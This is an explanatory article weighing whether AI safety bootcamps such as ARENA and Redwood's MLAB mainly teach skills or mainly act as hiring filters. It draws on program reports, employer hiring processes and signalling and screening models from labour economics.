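# Alignment bootcamps as hiring filters for AI safety organizations

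## What alignment bootcamps are and how safety organizations hire

An alignment bootcamp is a full-time course, usually two to six weeks long, that teaches strong programmers the machine learning they need for AI safety research. This research is technical work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part that tries to get a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A bootcamp has a set curriculum, exercises and teaching assistants, whereas a research fellowship usually lasts longer and gives each participant a mentor and a project.

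Bootcamp graduates often look for work at AI safety organizations, and some are hired. The course may have taught a hired graduate to do the job, or the graduate may already have been able to do it and come to the organization's notice through the entry test or a few weeks of visible work. People who design or fund bootcamps need to know which is more common, since a course built to teach would look rather different from one built to find people.

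### The format

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, is an example of the format in 2026. For its ninth run, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November, ARENA wanted about 30 people who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, care about AI safety and can explain how the course would help them contribute to it. It doesn't look for a particular degree or career. Applicants fill out a form, take a coding assessment and then have an online interview about their background and interests. Those admitted get about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, visa costs, housing and meals.

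ARENA made offers to only 5 or 6 percent of the 571 applicants for its eighth run, held in May and June 2026. Its impact report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another; the second figure matches the 27 people who started plus the eight who could not come. ARENA opened applications on 24 February, ran the coding test from 19 March to 5 April, interviewed applicants the following week and announced its decisions on 15 April. The organizers judged applicants mainly on technical aptitude, especially in Python, and on how likely they were to go into AI safety. They included the second criterion because the same skills would serve someone who wanted to build AI products.

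Participants attend lectures in the morning and spend most of the rest of the day on exercises. They work in pairs, writing code together, and teaching assistants help when a pair gets stuck. A typical task is to build a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then train it and generate text with it. After an optional week on the basics, ARENA has one week each on transformers and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), reinforcement learning (training by reward), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do). In the last week, participants do a capstone project, usually an attempt to replicate a research paper and perhaps extend it. The capstone is the part of the course most like research, because participants have the most say over what they work on.

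ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office it shares with several fellowships, many independent researchers and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. During its eighth run, at least two guests a week came to speak from the second week on, including people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Programs since 2018

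The forerunner of these courses was AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop series that began in 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. Guests spent about four days in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, at the organizers' expense. They attended talks and classes on reasoning and the risks of AI, but there was no engineering course. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the staff came mostly from the two organizations, and the guests came largely from groups such as functional programmers, because the organizers believed their way of thinking suited the problem. The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020.

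In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2019, MIRI wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops, of which it had run eight that year (MIRI, 2019). Its research team had gained eight people in two years.

Another employer ran the first bootcamp proper. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, held the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) from 3 to 22 January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) advertised three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organizations, with an optional fourth week for capstones. Buck Shlegeris, who had answered MIRI's enquiries about the AIRCS workshops in 2019, was by now at Redwood and designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The organizers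 expected about 20 people and ended up with 28.

Redwood planned a second run for August 2022 with about 40 places. Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, warned applicants to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and readings. In the first run, participants wrote BERT, an early Google language model, from scratch and loaded the published weights into their version, which works only if every layer is correct. Redwood presented MLAB as a course for people who wanted to learn, but it was also hiring, and it recruited both participants and teaching assistants from the first run.

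In the winter of 2022–23 Redwood ran the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which was more a research sprint than a bootcamp. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, offered pay to 30 to 50 people who would stay for at least a month. The first week followed the MLAB pattern of pair programming on prepared exercises. After that, small groups used Redwood's own methods and software to work out how a language model produces particular behaviors. Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests and had an interview, much as they would for a bootcamp. One of Redwood's stated reasons for running the program was that it might want to hire participants who produced valuable research.

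Since then, the main courses have come from organizers who are not hiring researchers themselves. ARENA started in 2023, and its second run began that May. ARENA chose a London office that MATS, a research fellowship, also used. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall name Redwood's MLAB among the curriculum's main sources, along with a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. ARENA recruits teaching assistants, but its graduates look for research jobs elsewhere. Philanthropy has provided at least part of its funding, including a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million at the time) listed in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025).

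Oxford has had shorter versions. Rio P announced a two-week MLAB there for about ten people, with two or three teaching assistants. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) later condensed ARENA's syllabus into a two-week course, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx). The first ran from 6 to 17 January 2025, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx*, and the fourth was due to run from 28 June to 10 July 2026. Each day is structured like ARENA's, and OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) lists building GPT-2 small, the smallest version of an early OpenAI model, as part of the course. Like ARENA, OAISI teaches people who then apply to other organizations.

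This change of organizer matters for any claim that bootcamps work as hiring filters. MIRI and Redwood could observe possible recruits directly and make an offer the following week. An employer can use what ARENA's staff notice about a participant only if somebody passes it on.

### How a safety organization hires

Most of the organizations where bootcamp graduates apply for jobs hire in stages, starting with the quickest steps. Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* describes a fairly standard sequence. Staff read a CV and some short written answers, then hold a 30-minute call. Candidates then do a take-home task of two to two and a half hours that resembles the real job, followed by typically three one-hour interviews and a final hour with the leadership.

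The take-home task is a work sample, a task that copies part of the job to judge a candidate. Nearly every organization in this field sets one, though the length varies. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, starts with a screening task of 20 minutes to a few hours. It later sets a paid task of five to ten hours, which its staff grade without knowing whose it is. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* calls the second task a "Skills Assessment/Work Trial", but it is short enough to count as a work sample. Some employers also check references. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit with similar hiring habits, describes its process for an animal welfare research post in *Our Hiring Process*. It pays candidates $225 for a five-hour task and ends by questioning two references.

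A work trial is a paid period of days to months in which the candidate does real work before the employer decides whether to hire them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, usually uses some combination of a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioral interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*. In an earlier job posting, METR's *Research Assistant*, the last stage was usually a trial of a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, takes on visiting researchers for one to three months to see whether they would suit a permanent post. It expects to invite a third to a half of them to stay, according to Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Only people with a visible research record are likely to skip the visiting stage.

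A bootcamp produces much more work to evaluate than these steps do. Apollo's process takes about seven hours of a candidate's time, from the first call to the last interview. Three weeks of MLAB, at eight hours a day and five days a week, came to 120 hours of programming. An employer can learn less from each of those hours, because participants write the code in pairs and the exercises are meant to teach, and in a course like ARENA most employers see none of the work. Still, few employers could watch 30 candidates for that long.

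### Five things a bootcamp can do

A bootcamp's obvious function is teaching. Skill transfer means only the abilities participants gain because of that teaching. ARENA's participants rate their own skills higher at the end of the program than at the start, but people who spent those five weeks studying at home would have improved too.

A bootcamp also selects its participants. Admission screening is the information about applicants' ability that a bootcamp gets from entry tests and interviews before teaching begins. For ARENA's eighth run, the organizers finished screening nearly six weeks before the course began.

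Observation is what staff or employers learn about participants' ability by watching them work once the course begins. Redwood's engineers could do this directly at MLAB. At ARENA it has happened second-hand. O'Rourke and McDougall report that just after the second run, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked whether any participants had stood out or might suit a job at their companies.

Bootcamps also let participants test their own fit for the work. Someone who has only read about interpretability can spend a week doing it and discover that they find it dull, or that they would happily do it for years. Participants need to know this whatever an employer may think of their code.

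Bootcamps also introduce participants to people who work at safety organizations. Participants eat lunch with them, hear them speak and ask them about jobs. An introduction can lead to an interview even if the participant has learned nothing from the course and nobody has assessed their ability.

Several of these involve signalling, which means taking part in a program, or citing it, so that others will infer ability from it. Listing ARENA on a CV may impress an employer who knows how few applicants get in, even if the employer hasn't seen any of the participant's work. The inference would hold just as well if the teaching were poor, as long as admission stayed hard.

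### Why a count of hires cannot tell them apart

Organizers and funders like to count graduates who find jobs in the field. In a hypothetical cohort of 30 people, for example, they might count the ten who work at safety organizations a year after the course.

Perhaps only two of the 30 participants could have passed an employer's work sample before the course, and the exercises brought eight more up to the standard. Teaching would then account for eight of the ten jobs. But perhaps all ten were good enough when they applied. The organizers chose the 30 from 500 applicants with a coding test similar to an employer's code screen, so people who did well on one would tend to do well on the other even without the course. If the organizers had admitted the 30 and then cancelled the course, the same ten might now have the same jobs. In that case, if employers would have found these ten anyway, the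 bootcamp added nothing. If employers interviewed them only because the bootcamp had admitted them, the admission screening was useful, but it could have served that purpose without the expense of weeks of teaching.

Observing participants during the bootcamp could produce the same placement figure. Suppose the entry test admitted ten strong candidates and twenty weaker ones who looked much the same on paper, and the teaching assistants could tell them apart by the third week. An employer with ten vacancies could then ask the assistants for names and hire the ten strong candidates. It would have filled the vacancies anyway, so it gained better hires, which a count of jobs does not measure.

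Now suppose that all 30 could have had jobs, but 20 of them learned during the course that they did not want one. Counting hires would class those 20 as failures, although sparing them a year in the wrong job may be the most useful thing the bootcamp did. Alternatively, the ten who were hired may have got their jobs because they happened to meet the right person. A real cohort would include a mix of these cases.

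For each participant, let *Y*₁ be 1 if they have a safety job after attending and 0 if not, and let *Y*₀ be the same measure if the program had never taken place. The count of hires is the sum of *Y*₁ over the cohort, which is ten. The bootcamp's effect on participants' employment is the sum of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but nobody can observe *Y*₀ for a person who attended. With ten hires, the effect could be ten jobs, zero, or negative if the course put off people who would otherwise have applied.

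Knowing *Y*₀ would still not show why the outcome changed, because better skills, a teaching assistant's recommendation and a well-timed introduction can each turn a 0 into a 1. Other evidence would help separate these causes: how the same people performed on the same task before and after the course, whether employers spoke to the staff before making an offer, and what happened to people who were offered a place but could not take it. ARENA's eighth run had eight people in that last group, which is a very small sample.

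## The case that bootcamps mainly screen

People who think bootcamps mainly screen believe that the graduates who get jobs were already good enough, or very nearly, when they arrived, and that the employer's main gain was finding them. On this view, the exercises are a very long work sample, though the teaching may still be good. The best evidence for this comes from Redwood, because it ran bootcamps and then hired people from them.

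### Redwood's hires

MLAB had 28 participants in January 2022. By May, when it was advertising the second run, Redwood Research had hired three of them and made an offer to a fourth, who turned it down for a job outside alignment. Redwood had also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job straight away.

Four offers among 28 people is 14 percent. But two thirds of the 28, about 19 people, were not free to work. Four offers among the other nine is 44 percent, a high rate similar to the one the Alignment Research Center expects for its visiting researchers.

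The 44 percent figure assumes that all four offers went to people who were free to work, which Redwood didn't state. A student about to graduate could have accepted an offer in January and started in the summer. If two of the four were such students, the rate among the nine available people falls to 22 percent. "About two thirds" is also imprecise, since the rate would be 50 percent with eight available people and 36 percent with eleven. Some of the nine may not have wanted a job at Redwood, and leaving them out would raise the rate.

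Even the lower figures fit the screening view, because the course was so short. Redwood admitted people who were already strong programmers and comfortable with about a year of university mathematics, and it had many more applicants than places. Three weeks may be enough to teach such a person to use a machine learning library, but it is much less likely to give someone the ability to do a research engineer's job if they lacked it before.

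Teaching is an even weaker explanation for why Redwood hired teaching assistants. For the second run, Redwood expected assistants to know the material already or to spend a free month studying it before the course. When a reader asked whether someone with little machine learning experience could qualify by using that month, the organizers replied that this was possible but unlikely, and that such a person would fit better as a participant. If Redwood chose its first assistants in a similar way, the assistants who made up half of its six hires from MLAB had little to learn from the lectures. But Redwood had been able to watch them for three weeks as they found and explained bugs in other people's code.

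This argument has gaps. Redwood didn't say how many assistants there were, so three hires could be most of them or a small fraction. Some may have been friends or contacts whom Redwood already rated highly, in which case it had screened them before MLAB began. People also learn by teaching, and Redwood told prospective assistants that the work would strengthen their own grasp of the curriculum.

Redwood also combined recruiting and the bootcamp in one job. Its list of previously filled roles included a "Recruiting and MLAB Lead", who managed its hiring strategy and worked on programs to "discover and develop great candidates". Redwood expected about half of the 40 participants in the second MLAB to be professionals. That would have meant about 20 people who might be free to take a job, compared with nine the first time, though Redwood didn't give hiring as the reason.

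### REMIX and ARC Evals

REMIX, the interpretability program that Redwood ran the following winter, was closer to a job. Nadeau and colleagues listed "Training and hiring" as one of its three purposes, along with producing research and learning to run large collaborations. Any job offer would depend on results rather than on finishing a syllabus.

The format would have made those results fairly easy to compare, because Redwood would have seen dozens of people attempt similar problems with the same tools and to the same standard. It planned to have every participant check their serious findings with causal scrubbing, its method for testing a proposed explanation of how a language model does something, and then submit their work for internal review. Causal scrubbing automatically generates many tests that the explanation should pass. Failing them can rule an explanation out, but passing them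 doesn't prove it correct.

Redwood was also looking for something that its entry tests could hardly measure. Among people with enough coding and mathematics, the core skill it wanted was "rigorous curiosity", a drive to think of every way a model might be producing a behavior and to eliminate the wrong ones by careful experiment. A month of experiments is a much better test of that curiosity than an interview. Redwood didn't publish how many people it hired from REMIX, so the program is evidence of what the organizers intended but little evidence of how well the screening worked.

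A second employer, ARC Evals (now METR), did report hires. It was a new project at the Alignment Research Center and started out in the same shared office as Redwood. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that Redwood's community building had been the project's biggest single source of hires, bringing in three employees and two people on work trials.

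The comment supports the screening view less directly than it first seems to. Barnes's "community building" category included people who had applied to Redwood or worked there, as well as MLAB and REMIX participants, and she didn't give separate numbers. An applicant whom Redwood rejected and ARC Evals hired would count toward the five without having attended a course. Barnes also said she was socially close to Redwood and so not really impartial. Redwood's programs may have helped ARC Evals choose whom to try, but the two work trials show that it still wanted to see these people work before deciding whether to hire them.

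Similarly, MIRI earlier found many of its recruits through the AIRCS workshops. These workshops had no engineering course, so the recruits' skill can't be credited to one.

### Why employers want to have seen someone work

Employers elsewhere in the field give a reason for valuing this kind of observation. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It chose a range of organizations, including AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety groups, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical research, and fewer were about governance.

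The interviewees' main difficulty was a shortage of senior people to supervise junior ones. Talented newcomers were plentiful, and sometimes organizations had money to pay them, but a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring gets worse. Suppose one has time for three junior colleagues. A new hire who needs twice the expected attention takes up two of those places, so the organization loses another junior researcher's work on top of the salary it pays the new hire. Organizations therefore become extremely selective and prefer people who will need little supervision.

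Employers want to know how a candidate behaves on an ordinary working day. MATS found that the dominant hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate, or having a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Interviewees considered this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. That makes sense, because a paper with six authors doesn't show which of them needed frequent help. Ordinary academic references aren't much use either. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher with a known reputation can compare the candidate with people the employer has met.

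Interviewees also expected AI to raise hiring standards. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding agents than junior engineers did, because they noticed badly designed code that junior engineers often accepted. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and judge which experiments are worth running. If they are right, employers will care less about the skills a bootcamp can drill in a few weeks and more about evidence of judgment.

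All this explains why an employer would hire from a program it had watched, but MATS was asking about fellowships, which usually give a participant one mentor for about three months. That mentor can later say how independent the person was. Some interviewees thought even three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, although others suggested trials of four weeks. Bootcamp participants work in pairs through an exercise sheet that sets each step, so independence is the quality staff are least likely to see before the capstone.

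The interviews also produced only impressions, with no counts. MATS has an interest in the conclusion, because its fellowship becomes more valuable if employers want to observe candidates for a long time. Still, Redwood and ARC Evals had behaved three years earlier in the way these employers described, which makes the account easier to believe.

The same preference could help to explain why some employers don't recruit from outside programs. MATS distinguished between research and implementation roles at the largest AI companies. Engineers in implementation roles build safety measures into the companies' products. The companies filled these roles mostly from their existing engineers, whose work they had already seen and who knew their systems.

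### Signalling without learning

Economists have long had a theory in which education gets people better jobs without making them better workers. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until some time after hiring them. The employer therefore offers a wage equal to what such an applicant is worth on average. Applicants who know they are better than average want a way to prove it that weaker applicants won't copy.

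In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2, and education teaches neither group anything useful for the job. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to everyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises anyone's pay by 1. That raise exceeds the cost of the education for the weaker group only if *y*\* is less than 1, and for the stronger group only if *y*\* is less than 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the education, so employers find that educated workers are worth 2 and have no reason to change what they pay.

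The bar sorts people equally well at 1.1 and at 1.9, but clearing it costs the stronger workers 0.55 at the lower level and 0.95 at the higher one, so the extra effort is wasted. The economist David Autor concludes more generally in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note for MIT students, that a free market can produce too much information of this kind, because its benefit to society may be less than its cost.

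A competitive bootcamp fits the first half of Spence's account. Passing a timed coding test takes a fluent programmer an afternoon and might take a weaker one months of practice, so employers learn something from admission. Some people argue that this is mostly how ARENA helps its graduates. But the course itself plays no part in this explanation, and Spence's model doesn't explain why Redwood would spend its engineers' time on teaching when it could have set the same test for ordinary job applicants.

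### Why a firm would teach for free

Autor studied a closer parallel, American temporary-help agencies, which supply office and factory workers to client firms for short assignments and often teach them computer skills for free. In a 1994 government survey of 1,002 branches, 78 percent offered some training and 65 percent taught computer skills. The courses were short, and slightly more than half of trainees got less than eleven hours. Workers trained in their own time, often before a first assignment, and could leave the next day.

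This was odd under standard theory, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Word processing is useful to any office. If an agency teaches it and then pays less than the trained worker is worth, another firm can offer more, so the agency never recovers its costs. The theory therefore predicts that workers will have to pay for such training themselves. MLAB is puzzling for the same reason, since any AI company can use a person who has learned to build and train a transformer, and Redwood couldn't make participants stay.

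Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, proposed that temp agencies recover the cost of the training because it shows them which workers are good.

1. Some workers are able and others are not, and training makes only the able ones more productive. Nobody knows for certain who is who, but each worker has a rough idea of their own ability.
2. Some agencies offer training and others don't. Workers choose between them, and those who think well of themselves have more to gain from training.
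3. While it trains people, an agency learns which of them are able. Other employers can see that a person has had the training but not how they did.
4. The agency keeps the able workers and offers the rest nothing, so they leave. A few able workers leave as well, for unrelated reasons such as moving house.
5. Outside employers can't tell one kind of leaver from the other, so they offer all of them the same low wage. The agency only has to match that wage to keep its able workers, and it charges clients what those workers are really worth.
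6. Later, ability becomes public. Clients hire the workers permanently and pay them in full.

Let *a* be the share of trainees who are able, *q* the share of workers who leave for unrelated reasons, and *t* the proportion by which training raises an able worker's output. With the output of an untrained able worker set at 1, the wage that outside employers offer a trained worker is

(1 + *t*) × *qa* / (*qa* + 1 − *a*).

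The fraction is the share of able people among those who have left.

In an invented example, an able worker produces $100 in each period, or $125 after training, and other workers produce nothing. Of 100 people who think well of their own ability and choose training, 80 are able. Five of those 80 leave for unrelated reasons, and the agency lets the other 20 people go. Outside employers see 25 leavers, five of whom are worth $125, and offer each of them the average value, $25. The agency keeps 75 able workers at $25 each and sends them to clients who pay $125 for each one. It earns $7,500 after wages, and if training cost $12.50 a head, it would still have $6,250 left.

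An agency that offers no training attracts workers who doubt themselves. Only 40 percent of them are able, and the agency pays them their average worth of $40. A worker who chooses training therefore gives up $15 now, but will earn an extra $25 in the final period if able. Confident workers have an 80 percent chance of being able, so they expect to gain $20 later and accept. Doubtful workers expect to gain only $10 and refuse. The offer of training therefore attracts the group with a higher share of able workers before the agency has tested anyone.

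The agency can recover the cost of the course only if it knows something about its trainees that its competitors don't. If competitors could also see who had done well, they would bid an able trainee's wage up to $125, leaving the agency nothing to cover that cost.

Autor's data fit the model reasonably well. Wages were about 2 percent lower at branches that offered training. Among branches of the same company, they were about 5 percent lower where training was open to everyone. Workers at training branches were also about 60 percent more likely to get a permanent job with a client in a given month. But this difference may partly reflect admission screening rather than the training, because those branches more often asked for a high school diploma, previous experience or a skills certificate.

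The agencies' practice suggests why an employer might want a course as well as a test. All the training Autor observed began and ended with an assessment. The first assessment measured what a person could already do, and the difference between the two showed how quickly they learned. A single test doesn't measure learning speed or motivation. In a working-paper version of the study, Autor defined ability as the ease and motivation with which a person learns job skills. A safety organization whose methods change every few months would presumably want to know this about a candidate too.

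### Where a charity differs from an agency

At the time of MLAB, Redwood was something like one of Autor's agencies. It taught general skills for free, watched participants learn, and made offers before most other employers knew how they had done. As a nonprofit with donors, it didn't need to recover the cost by paying its hires less than they were worth, and there is no sign that it did. Finding better recruits may have been enough to justify the cost.

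ARENA is further from the model because it makes no money from what it learns about its graduates. It doesn't hire them out or take a share of their pay. The advantage is that a charity loses nothing by telling every employer the truth. In the example above, an honest reference would have got $125 for each of the five able workers who left the agency and had to accept $25 because nobody could tell them from the rest. The disadvantage is that a charity has less reason to judge people carefully, since its staff may never find out that they misjudged a participant, whereas an agency that sends clients the wrong worker soon loses business.

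Self-selection may also work less well. In both Spence's model and Autor's, more able people find entry easier or more worthwhile. But the main cost of attending ARENA is five weeks of lost earnings, which is higher for an experienced engineer on a high salary than for a recent graduate between jobs. Some of the strongest candidates may stay away for that reason, and an employer who relied on bootcamps to find people would miss them.

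### Hired, and perhaps taught as well

A program can be an employer's best source of recruits and still have taught those recruits what they needed. Even the temp agencies, Autor's strong example of training used as a screen, taught something of value. Manpower, the largest of them, charged corporate clients $150 per person per day for the training it gave its own temps for free, and it trained about 35,000 of the clients' staff in each of two years. The clients already employed these people, so they had little need to screen them.

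It may be impossible to divide the credit between training and sorting. In the example of the 100 confident workers, each would be worth $80 to a client on average if the agency neither trained nor sorted them. Training all of them without sorting raises that to $100. Sorting them without training also raises it to $100, because the client gets only able people. Doing both raises it to $125, so whichever is counted first appears to add $20 and the other $25. When teaching helps able people most, a bootcamp that selects able people will also seem to teach well.

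Redwood's record is ambiguous in the same way. Barnes, whose comment is among the better evidence for screening, also called MLAB the best teaching or learning experience she had ever had, by a fairly wide margin. Redwood recommended the course to people who had no plans to do technical alignment research, which would make little sense if the course were only a hiring filter. And the four participants who got offers had just spent three weeks practising skills that Redwood had chosen, so they may have been the ones who learned the most.

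Their scores on the entry tests would help a little. If the four were already at the top when they applied, Redwood could probably have found them without the course. If they started in the middle and finished at the top, either they learned faster than the others or the tests underrated them. Redwood had good reason to make an offer under either explanation, so the offers alone can't show which is right.

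## The case that bootcamps mainly teach

People who run and attend bootcamps mostly describe them as places to learn. In its report on its second run, in 2023, ARENA called upskilling its main theory of impact, and it had aimed to give participants at least 240 hours for it. On this view, graduates do well in safety jobs because they learned skills they lacked when they arrived, and an employer would have been right to reject some of them a month earlier.

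The organizers' choice of participants fits this view. In *Apply to ARBOx2*, OAISI asked for people who were not yet familiar with mechanistic interpretability, which would be an odd request if the program were meant mainly to find researchers. ARENA admits strong programmers who know little about the methods safety researchers use. Twelve of the 26 people who finished its eighth run had a doctorate or were working on one, yet on arrival the group rated its competence in reinforcement learning at 3.0 out of 10.

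Some participants already have an offer of safety work when they start, so they have little to gain from a hiring filter. In ARENA's fifth run, eight people had firm offers of full-time safety work, most of which predated the course, and ARENA reports that they came largely because the content would help them do that work.

### How the teaching works

ARENA's exercises come in notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code for the learner to complete and run. Each notebook divides a piece of research software into small functions, explains what each function should do and supplies tests. A participant writes a few lines, runs the test and knows within minutes whether the code works. If the test fails, the mistake is probably in those few lines. Feedback is much worse in research code, where a mistake in a neural network often causes no error message. The model just learns badly, and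 the person who made the mistake may not notice for days.

ARENA's pace is fast. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former participant and teaching assistant who had become a research manager at MATS, estimates that participants work roughly six hours a day. Many notebooks contain more than anyone could finish in that time, so ARENA advises participants to skip some exercises or look at the solutions. Even so, some participants in the eighth run got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

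Pair programming forces people to explain what they are about to write, which tends to expose anything they only half understand. ARENA's participants fill in a two-minute form each evening, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with partners they work well with. When both partners are stuck, they can ask a teaching assistant for help through Slack. Most participants in the eighth run liked pair programming, though they disagreed about it more than about anything else. About ten of the 26 had some criticism of the morning lectures, usually that they were rushed, and a similar number praised them.

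All of this material is free online, so anyone could work through it at home. ARENA asks its participants how long they would have needed to learn it to the same standard on their own. In the four runs from April 2025 to June 2026, the average estimate was between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks, compared with four weeks of taught content. Participants in the eighth run estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.6 for the basics, 2.4 for interpretability and only 1.3 for evaluations. If they were right, the course saved them about five and a half weeks. That is a useful saving, but a capable person could fit the extra weeks of study into a summer.

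The estimate assumes that people studying alone would keep going, and many wouldn't. One participant in the eighth run told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, taught parts of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays in 2025, covering about one ARENA day's material each week, and 19 of its 21 participants finished. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, those 19 estimated their chances of completing the curriculum alone at 41.8 percent on average, and nine of them said 30 percent or less.

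Comparing 19 out of 21 with 41.8 percent would be unfair. Finishing TARA meant attending ten Saturdays and completing a project, on a shortened syllabus that left out reinforcement learning. Participants had also paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, refunded only if they finished. Still, even people willing to give up most of their Saturdays for three months thought they would more likely than not have failed on their own.

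### An example: building attention

The exercise on attention shows what someone can learn from this kind of teaching. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Calvin University's *376 Lab 3*, a class exercise on the same subject, explains attention through three more lists that the network computes for each token. The query represents the information the token needs, the key represents the information it has available, and the value is the content it can pass on.

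The learner has to write code for five steps:

1. Multiply each token's numbers by three learned matrices to get its query *q*, key *k* and value *v*.
2. Score each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adding up the results. Divide by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists.
3. Block every score that would let a token draw on later tokens, since those contain the words the model has to predict.
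4. Turn each token's remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. Add up the values of the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

For token *i*, the weight on an earlier token *j*, or on itself, is

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where the sum runs over every token *m* up to and including *i*. Suppose that *d* is 4 and that the third token's query gives products of 4, 0 and 2 with the first three keys. Dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The third token therefore takes most of its new content from the first.

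Each step takes a line or two of code but is easy to get wrong. Applying step 4 along the wrong axis of the table of scores produces plausible numbers and no error message. If step 3 is missing, the model does very well in training, because it can copy the answers, but produces nonsense when it has to write. A test that compares the result with a correct version catches both mistakes at once. University courses teach attention in much the same way. In University of Washington's *CSED503 HW4*, a 30-point exercise has students fill in a scaffold and check their code against the version built into PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. The stated purpose is to help them work with research code.

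After the exercise, a learner can put attention into a small transformer and train it. In ARENA's eighth run, participants' average confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and 16 of the 26 finished at 10. Safety researchers rarely need to build a transformer, but they often need to know where to look inside someone else's model. A person who has written the code for the weights can extract them from a trained model and look for an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A set of exercises from Transformer Circuits, an interpretability research website, goes further by having learners choose an attention head's weights by hand so that it carries out a given algorithm.

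Much of the later material depends on this knowledge. In *New ARENA material*, from early 2026, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, recommends doing the transformer exercises before any of the new sets. In one of those sets, learners build linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones.

### What participants report

ARENA asks participants to rate themselves before the first day and again on the last, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), on broad subjects and particular tasks. The tasks include finding a circuit (a group of network components that together do one job) and building a DQN agent (a program that learns to play simple games by estimating how much reward each move will bring). The table gives the average ratings before and after each run.

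| | ARENA, run 5 | ARENA, run 6 | ARENA, run 7 | ARENA, run 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Apr–May 2025 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| PyTorch | 5.0 → 7.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Finding a circuit | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
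| Building a DQN agent | 4.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 4.2 → 9.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants in run 7 and all 26 who finished run 8, which one other person left partway through, so the gains can't come from hearing only from satisfied participants. Ratings rose by at least two points on every line of the table in every run, and by nearly five for designing an evaluation in run 5. Participants also finished with higher ratings for the tasks than for the subjects. That seems reasonable, because someone who has just built a DQN agent knows they can do it but has seen only one week of reinforcement learning, which is a large field.

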